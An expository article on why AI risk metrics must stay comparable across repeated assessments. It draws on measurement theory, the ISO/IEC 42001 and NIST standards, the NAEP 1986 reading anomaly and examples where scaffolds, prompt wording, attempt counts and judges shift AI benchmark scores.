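# Keeping AI risk metrics comparable across repeated assessments

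## What it means for two risk assessments to be comparable

An AI risk assessment is a structured attempt to find out what harm an AI system could cause and how likely that harm is. Developers, government institutes and outside testing organisations carry out these assessments, usually more than once. A developer that releases a new model wants to compare it with the last one. When a model that could only write text gains a web browser or a computer terminal, earlier tests no longer describe it. Some organisations also publish risk reports at set intervals, whether or not a new model has come out. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives another reason to repeat assessments. Some risks are latent at first and grow as the system adapts, so early and late measurements can differ.

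Readers of a repeat assessment want to know whether the risk has risen or fallen since the last one. They can tell only if the two results are comparable, meaning that any difference between the results comes from a difference between the systems and not from a change in the test method.

Most assessments report a risk metric, a number or a graded level such as "medium" or "high" that serves as an indirect sign of how much risk a system poses. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and a test score alone gives neither. A test measures a narrower property, called the construct, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack. Decisions can still depend on the metric. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda, describes risk thresholds, often based on model evaluations, that require specific action once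 a system crosses them. A false rise or fall in the metric could therefore hold back a harmless system or let a dangerous one through.

### One result, and the difference between two

Suppose a laboratory measures cyberattack ability with 100 hacking exercises. In each, the model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A scaffold, which is the software around the model, gives it tools and manages its steps. A script checks whether the model found the text, and an analyst turns the successes into a score. The assessment instrument is everything used to produce a result for a system, including the tasks, the test conditions, the scorer and the statistical analysis. In spring, model A solves 40 exercises. In autumn, its successor, model B, solves 55, but the laboratory has switched to a newer scaffold since the spring test. The two scores begin a series, which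 is a run of successive results that people read as a trend.

Each score is the system's true level seen through the instrument, plus noise:

Y = f(θ) + e

Here θ is the true level of the construct, which nobody observes directly. The function f stands for the instrument: it gives the average score that a system of level θ would get over a great many runs. The term e is the luck of one particular run. With the subscript 1 for spring and 2 for autumn, the difference between the two scores splits into three parts:

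Y₂ − Y₁ = [f₁(θ₂) − f₁(θ₁)] + [f₂(θ₂) − f₁(θ₂)] + [e₂ − e₁]

The left-hand bracket is the real change, as the spring instrument would have measured it. The middle bracket is the instrument effect, the part of the difference caused by changing the instrument. The right-hand bracket is noise.

In an invented example, model A scores 40 in spring and model B scores 55 in autumn on a new scaffold. On the old scaffold, model A would average 41 and model B 47, so the real change is 6 points. The new scaffold raises model B's average to 54, an instrument effect of 7 points. Chance lowers model A's score by one point and raises model B's by one, which adds 2 points of noise. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell how much of the 15-point difference comes from each source.

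The instrument effect can also differ between systems. Model A might have gained only 3 points from the new scaffold, because a weaker model makes poorer use of better tools. Measured on the autumn instrument, the real change would then be 12 points and the instrument effect 3. Both ways of splitting the 15 points are arithmetically correct. The laboratory therefore cannot measure the new scaffold's effect on one model and subtract that figure from every later score.

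Noise is the easier problem. If the 100 exercises count as independent tries, the difference between 40 and 55 has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could account for a good part of it. Some of that chance variation cancels out when both models are tested on the same exercises. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) recommends taking several measurements and reporting their average and standard deviation, so that readers can tell random changes from real ones. Repetition does not remove the instrument effect, however, so the average of a hundred autumn runs of model B would still settle near 54.

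Survey researchers faced the same difficulty long before AI evaluators. In *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, a study of repeated questions in a large American social survey, Smith and Stephenson distinguish two purposes of repeating a measurement: calculating measurement error and measuring true change. Two results alone cannot separate error from change, so evaluators must assume the system stayed the same if they treat the difference as error. To treat it as change, they need separate evidence of how large the error is and that the instrument stayed the same.

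### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Comparability is easy to confuse with three other properties of a measurement. The table gives a working definition of each, with a case from the hacking example where that property holds but another fails.

| Property | Working definition | A case where it holds and another fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same team runs the same instrument on the same system again and gets nearly the same result | Ten runs of model A all land near 41 and ten runs of model B near 54. Comparability fails, because the scaffold changed in between |
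| Reproducibility | Another team follows the written procedure and gets nearly the same result | Two laboratories both find that a model solves 90 exercises, because its training data contained the solutions. Validity fails: the score reflects memory |
| Validity | The instrument measures the construct that its users want to measure | Five long intrusions into a copy of a company network come close to a real attack, but with so few tasks the score swings from run to run. Repeatability fails |
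| Comparability | A difference between two results reflects a difference between the systems | An unchanged multiple-choice quiz tracks the security knowledge of four successive models. Validity fails if the construct is the ability to break in |

A result can be repeatable without being reproducible. For example, a laboratory with an unpublished scaffold may get the same score every time while nobody else can obtain it.

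Piorkowski and colleagues treat both as one property, reliability, which requires a metric to give the same value as long as the system does not change, whoever does the measuring. Their list of desirable properties also includes validity and significance, which requires that different values for two models indicate a meaningful difference in risk. Significance is close to comparability, but they define it for two models under the same metric, and nothing on their list covers a metric that changes between assessments. Small error bars on 40 and on 55 are therefore not enough to justify subtracting one from the other.

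Current practice also falls short on the simpler properties. Song and colleagues judge that AI risk measurement generally lacks standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that benchmarks and audits often have weak validity. They distinguish internal validity (the test captures a capability rather than a quirk of test-taking), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and construct validity (the test captures an abstract concept such as deception). They argue that better measurement would allow more reliable comparisons between systems and reduce the need for large safety margins. Their document is a statement of research priorities and does not quantify these weaknesses.

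### Real change, recalibration and redefinition

Some changes to an instrument damage a series more than others. The most useful vocabulary for these changes comes from research on organisations. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) proposed the terms alpha, beta and gamma change for studies that question people before and after a programme meant to change how they work. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) gives compact definitions.

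In gamma change, respondents redefine the thing they are rating between one questionnaire and the next. "Peer leadership" may mean something else to them after a course on leadership, which makes comparing their answers from before and after almost meaningless. In beta change, respondents keep the same definition but recalibrate their scale, so that behaviour they once rated 2 now gets a 3. Alpha change is real change in the thing being rated, while its meaning and the scale stay fixed. It is what remains once a researcher has ruled out the other two.

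All three have counterparts in AI assessment.

- **Real change.** Model B solves 47 of the 100 exercises where model A solved 41, with the same scaffold, step limits and scorer, and over enough runs to exclude luck.
- **Recalibration.** Experts grade from 1 to 5 how much a model's answers would help an attacker. After a year of reading answers from stronger models they expect more, and give a 2 to an answer that would earlier have earned a 3. The series shows a fall in risk when the answers have not changed at all.
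- **Redefinition.** At one assessment "cyber risk" means writing attack code for a known flaw on request. At the next it means planning and carrying out an intrusion unaided. Both assessments report a level called "cyber risk", and the levels refer to different abilities.

In the equation, recalibration changes f but not θ. The old results remain usable if someone can work out how the new f relates to the old one. Redefinition replaces θ with a different quantity, and no conversion formula can fix that. This causes a break in series, a point after which results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Recalibration also causes a break if nobody works out how the two versions of f are related.

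Bedeian and colleagues also propose a way to detect and correct for recalibration. On each occasion, respondents rate their workplace both as it is and as they would like it to be. The ideal ratings don't measure the actual workplace, so a systematic shift in them suggests that respondents are using the scale differently. The researcher fits a straight line, Y′ = a + bX, that predicts each person's later ideal ratings from the earlier ones. If a is 0 and b is 1, the scale has not changed. If b is 1 but a differs from 0, the whole scale has shifted by a constant amount. If b differs from 1, the size of the scale's intervals has changed. The researcher then uses the same line to convert the earlier ratings of the actual workplace to the later scale, and counts any remaining difference as real change. If the earlier and later ideal ratings barely correlate, the researcher does not make this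 correction, since respondents may have redefined the question or the survey may have been done badly.

The procedure assumes that respondents use the same yardstick for both kinds of rating on a given day. It also counts any true shift in a person's ideal as redefinition, without requiring evidence. AI evaluators can check for changes in grading more reliably because a stored transcript of a model's answers cannot change. If graders rate a batch of last year's transcripts again and the scores are one point lower, the graders' standard has changed. A new model that scores 2 this year is then equivalent to an old one that scored 3 last year.

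Distinguishing recalibration from redefinition sometimes takes judgement. If the laboratory adds 50 harder exercises to its 100, the new score may measure the same ability on a longer scale, or it may also measure another ability, such as keeping track of a plan for hours. The answer depends on how precisely the laboratory defined its construct beforehand. Redefinition can also be justified. Bedeian and colleagues mention that a company may deliberately train its managers towards a new common understanding of a term, and a laboratory may have equally good reasons to broaden what it means by "cyber risk".

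### What the standards require

Two widely used documents on AI risk management differ on comparability. One is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the 2023 text without deviations. Clause 6.1.2 requires an organisation to design its risk assessment process so that repeated assessments "can produce consistent, valid and comparable results". The 2023 text remains in use, and the Slovenian standards institute (SIST) adopted it as a European standard in *Information technology* (2026).

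The phrase comes from information security. The corresponding clause of ISO/IEC 27001, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management systems — Requirements* (third edition, 2022), is stricter because it requires a process that "ensures" such results, while the AI standard requires only a process that can produce them. Organisations under ISO/IEC 27001 must also repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals, or when significant changes are proposed or occur, according to the text of clause 8.2 in *ISO 27001 Clause 8.2 Information Security Risk Assessment*, a guide by the consultancy High Table.

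ISO/IEC 42001 defines "risk" and "measurement" but not "comparable", and it lets each organisation adopt a view of risk that suits its context. Its requirement for comparable results therefore concerns one organisation's assessments over time, and two organisations can both conform and still produce results that can't be compared with each other.

The other document is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework with a companion playbook of suggested actions. Under its *Measure* function, the appropriateness of AI metrics is to be "regularly assessed and updated", because AI and the methods for measuring it are evolving, and a system's data, model and settings of use can change. NIST advises organisations to develop new metrics when existing ones prove insufficient. It also warns that people can game a metric or come to rely on it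 in ways its makers did not expect. NIST says it is revising the framework, but the changes it lists from the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, not measurement.

An organisation can easily be following both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST has published a table that matches parts of its framework to clauses of the standard. Suppose that by the following spring most real intrusions begin with stolen cloud passwords, but none of the laboratory's 100 exercises involves a cloud service, or that new models solve nearly all of the exercises, which evaluators call saturation. In either case, NIST's advice is a reason to use new exercises, but the demand for comparable results is a reason to keep the old ones.

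The same tension exists within the ISO clause, which requires results to be valid as well as comparable. A test that misses the main route of attack is losing its validity. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires continual improvement of the whole management system. These requirements do not logically contradict each other, because "can produce" does not oblige an organisation to make every pair of results comparable, and a regular review of a metric may end with a decision to keep it. They conflict in practice when a better test differs from the one used before, because the new results may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

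There is little guidance on how to make the change. Clause 6.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, as printed by the Bureau of Indian Standards, is a single sentence requiring organisations to change their management system "in a planned manner". NIST recommends documenting test sets, metrics and tools so that assessments can be repeated. A laboratory that followed both would know exactly what it had changed between spring and autumn, but it would still have to work out for itself whether its results of 40 and 55 are comparable.

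## The argument for keeping the instrument fixed

A laboratory that reports a rise in cyber risk since spring is claiming that its models have changed. To support that claim, it has to separate the change in the models from the effect of changing the instrument. Two results from different instruments aren't enough to do that, so the laboratory must either keep the instrument fixed or measure how changing it affects the results. If it does neither, it can still publish both results, but it can't call the difference between them a trend.

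With only the scores of 40 and 55, even the direction of the real change is uncertain, because a real fall of 5 points and an instrument effect of 20 would also produce them. Outside knowledge can make some combinations implausible, since few people would expect a much larger model to be worse at hacking than its predecessor. Such knowledge may settle the direction of a change, but rarely the size.

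### Four results instead of two

Suppose the laboratory writes a new set of 100 exercises. It runs its old and new models on both sets, enough times that noise no longer matters. The numbers are again invented.

| | Old test | New test | Effect of changing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| New model | 47 | 55 | +8 |
| Change between models | +7 | +5 | |

If the laboratory had only the old model's score on the old test and the new model's score on the new test, it would report a rise of 15 points. When both models take the same test, the rise is 7 points on the old test and 5 on the new one, so the change of test accounts for 8 or 10 of the 15 points, depending on which test is used for the comparison.

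The two like-for-like answers differ because the new test, like the new scaffold in the earlier example, does not raise both models' scores by the same amount. The new model may have improved mainly at attacks on websites, for example, and the new test may contain fewer of those. Or the new exercises may come with clearer instructions, which help a weak model more than a strong one. The difference does not arise because percentage scores bunch up near 100, where few unsolved exercises remain. Statisticians often allow for bunching by using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, and the rise in log-odds is still larger on the old test (0.29) than on the new one (0.20).

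Both 7 and 5 are valid figures, because each describes improvement on a particular set of exercises. The 7 is useful to readers who have followed the old series, and the 5 to those who will follow the new one. A laboratory that publishes both also shows that improvement on either test accounts for less than half of the 15-point difference.

If nobody can run the old model any longer, the laboratory can't obtain its score of 50 on the new test. It can still run the new model on the old test and report a rise of 7 points, but it can't measure the 5-point rise on the new test. To place the old model in the new series, it would have to assume that the new test adds 8 points to both models' scores, which would give the old model 48 instead of 50. If the old test has also become unusable, perhaps because its solutions have leaked, the laboratory has only the scores of 40 and 55. A laboratory that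 plans to change its test therefore has good reason to keep working copies of the old model and the old test until it has run both models on both tests.

### The NAEP reading anomaly

In one case from American school testing, officials had only two results and had to wait for more. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which Congress requires, tracks what pupils know over time. In the 1980s it tested national samples of about 100,000 children aged 9, 13 and 17. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran it under contract, introduced a new design in 1984. Pupils received different booklets of questions, and a statistical model placed their results on one scale. The model assumes that a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends only on the pupil's ability and the properties of the question. As NAEP's *Context Effects* explains, the question's position in the booklet,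 the questions around it and the time limits should therefore make no difference.

ETS used the new design for the second time in 1986. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) reports that the estimated reading performance of 17-year-olds had fallen too steeply since 1984 to be credible. The 9-year-olds' results fell less, and the 13-year-olds' results rose slightly.

In *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (1988), Rothman reported several reasons why officials disbelieved the drop. Scores looked normal for the middle age group and in the other subjects tested that year. Test publishers and state officials had seen no similar fall in their own reading tests. Chester Finn, an assistant secretary at the US Education Department, also suspected the test but allowed that something might have gone wrong with reading itself.

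The instrument had changed in many ways between the two assessments:

- **Timing.** Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, described a plan to replace three testing periods in the school year with a single one in spring. A later review found that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 test.
- **Pupils.** The plan also changed the definition of the age groups. The school grades tested alongside them moved from 4, 8 and 12 to 3, 7 and 11.
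- **Booklets.** Questions carried over from 1984 appeared in different places and next to different questions. Pupils also had to answer more questions about their background.

ETS staff first tried to explain the drop from the data they already had. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes to the assessment, and they concluded that the effect of those changes could not be estimated from existing data. Even with full access to the records of both assessments, the team was in the same position as a reader who sees only 40 and 55.

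The Education Department also appointed a panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel. Most of them blamed the design and administration of the test, as Rothman reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988). They noted that the gap between strong and weak readers was much wider in 1986, and thought the earlier date and the extra questions might have hurt weaker pupils most. They also suspected that the 1984 results had been unusually high. School reforms in 1983 may have led more weak pupils to drop out for a time, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who remained.

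One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented. She argued that the declines were real and pointed to changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics in the early grades. Haertel answered that curricula do not change fast enough to explain so large a drop. His answer was plausible, but the two sets of results could not show who was right.

In the 1988 assessment, ETS gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of pupils, which supplied the missing comparison.

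| Pupils of | 1984 version | 1986 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Tested | Not tested |
| 1986 | Not tested | Tested |
| 1988 | Tested | Tested |

Nobody could retest the pupils of 1984 or 1986 the way a laboratory can retest a stored model. But the difference in 1988 scores between the two versions estimates the instrument effect, provided the samples are alike. Analysts can subtract that effect from the 1986 results to estimate how the pupils of 1986 would have scored on the 1984 version. This correction assumes that the change of version affected the pupils of 1986 and 1988 equally, and the four-cell example shows how such an assumption can fail.

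According to Rothman's *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), Zwick, Beaton and colleagues concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990) that average reading proficiency had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large drops first seen in 1987 probably resulted from asking the 1984 questions in a different context.

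The new design seems to have raised 13-year-olds' results while lowering those of the other two age groups, since the 13-year-olds' original figures showed a slight rise and the corrected ones a slight decline. A single correction for all pupils would have made the 13-year-olds' trend less accurate. The new analysis also gives Chall's view limited support. There was some real decline, but it was small, and slow changes in teaching don't easily explain a recovery within two years.

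The researchers said the results were not fully understood, and NAEP again left 1986 out of its published trend. Almost three decades after the panel, Haertel still thought the causes might never be fully known, though by then experts attributed much of the problem to the position and context of questions. According to NAEP's technical documentation, changing the context of questions or the time pressure can add unacceptably large errors when assessors want to measure small changes over time.

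The 1990 report ended with the advice "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) credits the phrase to Albert Beaton and describes it as a guiding rule for NAEP. Taken literally, the maxim is stricter than the argument behind it, which allows a change if someone measures its effect. Beaton himself, in a passage that Haertel quotes, praised "bridge" samples, groups of pupils tested with the old methods while others take the new test, because they allow innovation while keeping results comparable with the past. The change determines how thorough the bridge must be. The 1990 report also recommended that new questions count towards long-term trends only after they have appeared in two consecutive assessments. ETS's next contract required extensive field tests of any new design.

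### Choosing the instrument after seeing the result

A second argument for keeping the instrument fixed is that assessors may have a stake in the result. A developer that must delay a release when a score crosses a threshold has a reason to prefer a low score, while an organisation that raises money by warning about AI may prefer a high one. If either can change the instrument after seeing the results, it can pick a version that produces the trend it prefers.

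The four scores in the hacking example easily allow for this, even though all of them are genuine. A laboratory can report a rise of 15, 7 or 5 points, depending on which two scores it compares. It can also report a fall of 3 by comparing the old model's 50 on the new test with the new model's 47 on the old test.

Random error gives a laboratory even more room to pick a favourable result. Suppose a model's ability has not changed, and a laboratory tries five equally defensible versions of its test. Each version is right on average, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of the five results will on average be about 6 points too low. A laboratory that publishes only that result will report a fall in risk, even though none of the tests is biased.

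This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because people tend to look harder for faults in a result that surprises or displeases them. The NAEP panel raised the possibility that the 1984 scores were too high while trying to explain the fall that followed. ETS also decided to withhold the 1986 trend only after seeing it. The decision was defensible because outside experts reviewed the evidence and ETS ran a new test that could have confirmed the fall. In Rothman's account of the panel, Haertel warned that an assessment does little good if people look for other explanations whenever it produces a surprise.

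Measuring the instrument effect does not remove this freedom, since a laboratory with all four scores can still choose whether to headline a rise of 7 or a rise of 5. Before seeing the scores, it also has to commit to the series it will report and the reasons that would justify a change. Rules on who may change a metric make that commitment harder to evade. Announcing a change in advance is also not enough, because it leaves the size of the instrument effect unknown.

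A fixed test limits what the assessor can do, but a developer that knows the exercises still has an incentive to train its next model to pass them.

### A fixed instrument can be wrong

A laboratory could follow both arguments and still track the wrong thing for years. NAEP ran into this problem with its long-term trend assessment, a separate series that preserves comparisons with the 1970s. Haertel reports that its reading content still follows objectives from 1979–80 and its mathematics content follows objectives from 1981–82. The governing board suspended a parallel science series in 2004, mainly because much of its content was seriously out of date. Shepard (2022) warns in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* that a test can fail to detect real progress if it keeps an old definition of a subject while the field changes.

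A constant error in a fixed test does not distort the trend, but a growing error does. If a test always reads 10 points too high, every score is wrong, but the change between scores is right because the error cancels out. But if attackers move to cloud services and none of the laboratory's exercises involves one, scores may stay flat while the risk rises. The series would still be accurate for the abilities in the test, but it would be misleading as a measure of cyber risk.

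The objection therefore shows that a fixed instrument is not enough to establish a trend in risk, but it does not justify changing the instrument without measuring the effect of the change. A laboratory that switches to cloud exercises without running the old model on them gets a better measure of current risk, but still doesn't know how much the risk has changed.

An alternative is to update the test, as NAEP's board does with its main assessment. In 2005 the board revised the mathematics test for grade 12, the last year of school, raising algebra from 25 to 35 per cent of the questions and cutting number properties and operations from 20 to 10 per cent. It judged the change large enough to end the old trend line and start a new one, on a scale from 0 to 300 instead of 0 to 500. The board revised the test again in 2009, but a study comparing the two versions found them similar enough to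 continue the series. Both times, the board updated the content without presenting the unmeasured effect of a new test as a change in pupils' ability.

### Is a long trend worth the cost?

Someone deciding whether to release a model this week mainly needs to know what it can do now. This is an argument for using the best current test and accepting that older results lose their value. Shepard, who is more moderate, considers comparisons between adjacent assessments more important than comparisons across many decades, and recommends small, frequent revisions. NAEP's budget decisions suggest a similar priority. Its long-term trend tests planned for 2016 were postponed to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly for budgetary reasons.

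For a release decision, the best current test should take priority over an old one, but interpreting a current score often depends on comparing it with past results. Suppose a laboratory set its safety threshold at 50 on the old test. A new model scores 47 on that test, which is below the threshold, and 55 on the new test, which is above it. The laboratory can't say which result should count until it knows what score on the new test corresponds to 50 on the old one.

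Long series also let researchers answer questions that short ones can't. NAEP's 1988 reading results showed that pupils aged 9 and 17 were reading better than in 1971, but most of the small improvement had come in the 1970s, before the school reforms of the 1980s (Education Week, 1990). A series that began with the reforms could not have shown the earlier improvement.

Shepard's small revisions reduce the problem, but their effects can add up. She reports that average reading scores on NAEP's main assessment rose by only 4 points in grade 4 and 3 points in grade 8 between 1992 and 2019. Four revisions that each added an unnoticed point could have produced the entire grade 4 gain. Mathematics scores rose by 27 points in grade 4 and 19 in grade 8 between 1990 and 2019, so the same 4-point error would not explain most of the gain in either grade. The smaller the change an assessor wants to detect,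 the more strictly it must control the instrument. A 3-point instrument effect will not reverse a 30-point difference between two models, but it could account for most of a reported 5-point fall in risk.

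## The parts of an instrument: tasks, test conditions, scorers and raters

Holding an instrument fixed means keeping the scaffold, budget, scorer and formula the same, as well as the questions, because changing any of them can change the published score.

| Part | What can change while the questions stay the same |
|---|---|
| Task wording | The phrasing, the order of the options, the format of the answer |
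| Scaffold and tools | What the model remembers between steps, whether it can run code or search the web |
| Budget | Limits on time, money or text, and how long the model reasons before it acts |
| Number of attempts | One try per task or several, and whether the best try or the average counts |
| Scorer | Whether a program, a person or another model judges the result |
| Combining rule | How many separate scores become one number or level |

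How far a change in one part moves a score depends on the other parts as well as on the model.

### Task wording

Psychologists check a questionnaire by giving people the same form twice, or two forms that should measure the same thing. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to language models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They measured the models' attitudes to gambles rather than how dangerous the models are, but their design would suit any test that asks a model questions.

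In their basic question, the model chooses between a sure payment and a gamble that pays 20 units of play money half the time and otherwise nothing. The researchers test eleven sure payments from 5 to 15 units and ask about each amount 50 times. They use the answers to estimate the model's certainty equivalent, the sure payment it treats as worth the same as the gamble. A model that goes by the average payoff switches to the sure payment at about 10 units, while a risk-averse model switches at a lower amount.

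Sampling stability is the standard deviation of this estimate when the prompt stays the same. Perturbation stability is how far the estimate moves when the researchers change something that should not matter. They changed the answer format, the order of the two options, and whether they showed the model all eleven payments together or one at a time. They also wrote 37 rewordings (such as "5 in 10 times" for "50%") and 31 versions with an extra sentence, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. For the rewordings and extra sentences, perturbation stability is the range of the 80 per cent of estimates that vary least. Both measures are in units of play money, and lower values mean steadier estimates.

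| What the researchers changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments together or one at a time | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

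These figures show Claude Opus 5 to be less stable than the others, although the paper's text calls it substantially more stable. Showing the payments one at a time instead of together moved its estimate by about 1.5 units. For comparison, the estimate for OpenAI's full-size models rose by 1.9 units between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6, from 7.57 to 9.49. A change of layout could therefore be mistaken for most of a change between generations.

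Some of Opus 5's spread may be noise. If 0.312 describes the random error in each estimate, two estimates would differ by about 0.35 on average by chance alone, and the closest 80 per cent of 37 estimates would span 0.7 to 0.8 units. The effects of layout and option order are well above that level, while those of rewording and extra sentences are barely above it.

The researchers also tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes. Newer and larger models were generally steadier, possibly because newer models more often calculate the average payoff, which gives the same answer however the question is phrased. Older models came closer to the average payoff when the layout made the calculation easy. If a laboratory rewords its questions between testing an old model and a new one, the change may therefore affect the old model's score more, and a check on the new model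 alone would miss this.

A model that responds consistently to rewording can also still respond differently when the content changes. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly reacted to new phrasing, but it became more cautious as Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, it accepted about 8 per cent less than the average payoff. Updating the sums of money in an old question can therefore change the instrument, even if the question looks the same.

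### Scaffold and tools

A much larger effect appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the non-profit benchmark developer ARC Prize, reports two scores for the model on the same set of tasks, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people.

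The scores come from two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. Under the Standard harness, all models work through one bare interface, and each chooses for itself what to write down for later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

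The two headline scores differ in scaffold and in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting. The 62.7 comes from the highest effort setting and the 99.9 from a lower one. ARC Prize also published the scores at every setting, so readers can compare the scaffolds at equal effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
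|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Changing the scaffold added between 36 and 81 points to the same model's score on the same games.

*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW had published that comparison itself. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The rise on the Standard harness therefore accounts for 55 points of the 92-point difference, and changing the scaffold and the effort setting accounts for the other 37. Both parts include some noise, because each score comes from a single run.

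OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that helps explain why the scaffold matters so much. When OpenAI examined Sol's games, it found two problems with the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action, so Sol lost its plans and had to work out the game again at every turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol lost the record of its earliest moves.

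OpenAI then ran the public games with reasoning retained and with compaction in place of deletion. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed. OpenAI also had an interest in a higher score, but the result is plausible because ARC Prize later found a large effect from the same kinds of features with Astra.

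METR, another evaluation organisation, made its own comparison of two test infrastructures when it moved its tasks to new software.

Results can also differ with the tools a model is given. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize does not let models run code by default, but it also tried Astra in a third scaffold that allows this. For one maze game, the model wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such tools.

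### Budget and number of attempts

Astra's scores also varied with reasoning effort when the scaffold stayed the same. The lowest and highest scores were 45 points apart on the Standard harness but only 3 points apart on the Provider Adapter. A laboratory that had tested effort settings only on the Provider Adapter might have concluded that effort hardly mattered. On the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort, though chance could explain part of that difference because each setting was run only once.

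Limits on spending and limits on effort have different effects. On the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort was the cheapest, at $26,098, while the run without reasoning cost $49,791. ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 per run. All twelve Astra runs exceeded that cap, so applying it strictly would have ruled out all of these scores.

A published score can also change because of the effort setting. TNW reports that OpenAI changed Sol's published score on the ExploitBench benchmark from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent after Astra's launch. The higher score reflects a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. Both scores may be genuine, but a reader who saw only the change might think that Sol's ability had doubled.

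The number of attempts matters because language models do not behave the same way each time. If a model has a chance p of solving an exercise, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Model A solves 41 of the laboratory's 100 hacking exercises on average. If it has a 41 per cent chance on every exercise, allowing three attempts and counting the best one raises its expected score to 79. If it always solves the same 41 exercises and no others, three attempts leave the score at 41. To convert a one-attempt score into a three-attempt score, the laboratory therefore needs the record of successes and failures on each exercise, not just the average.

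Scoring the best attempt suits a threat in which an attacker can try repeatedly without being noticed. Averaging attempts is closer to one in which a single failure raises the alarm. A laboratory can report both from the same runs, as long as it does not switch between them partway through a series. ARC Prize uses a single run, which keeps the procedure simple and cheap but leaves the noise in each score unmeasured.

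### The scorer

A program can check whether a model found a hidden piece of text, and apply the same test every time, but it can't easily judge whether a page of advice would help someone build a weapon. For such questions, evaluators use people or, increasingly, another language model. The judge is part of the instrument, so replacing it with a newer model can shift the scores even if the answers stay the same.

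Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) examined this problem outside risk assessment in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* They had GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash rate call-centre conversations on 213 metrics of the speakers' states, such as emotions. They tested whether each model repeated its own ratings and whether the three models agreed. Only 31 metrics met their criteria.

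Some of the other metrics became stable after averaging. The researchers use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the conversations and not from rating error. If a single rating has a reliability of r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75. The average may therefore be reliable enough to follow a trend, even when a single rating is too unreliable to justify a decision about one conversation.

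Repeatability also depends on the task, so high repeatability on one kind of judgement is little evidence of it on another. Krzemińska and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and Kosinski (2024) in which GPT-4 rated the personalities of 226 public figures ten times, with reliability between 0.95 and 0.98.

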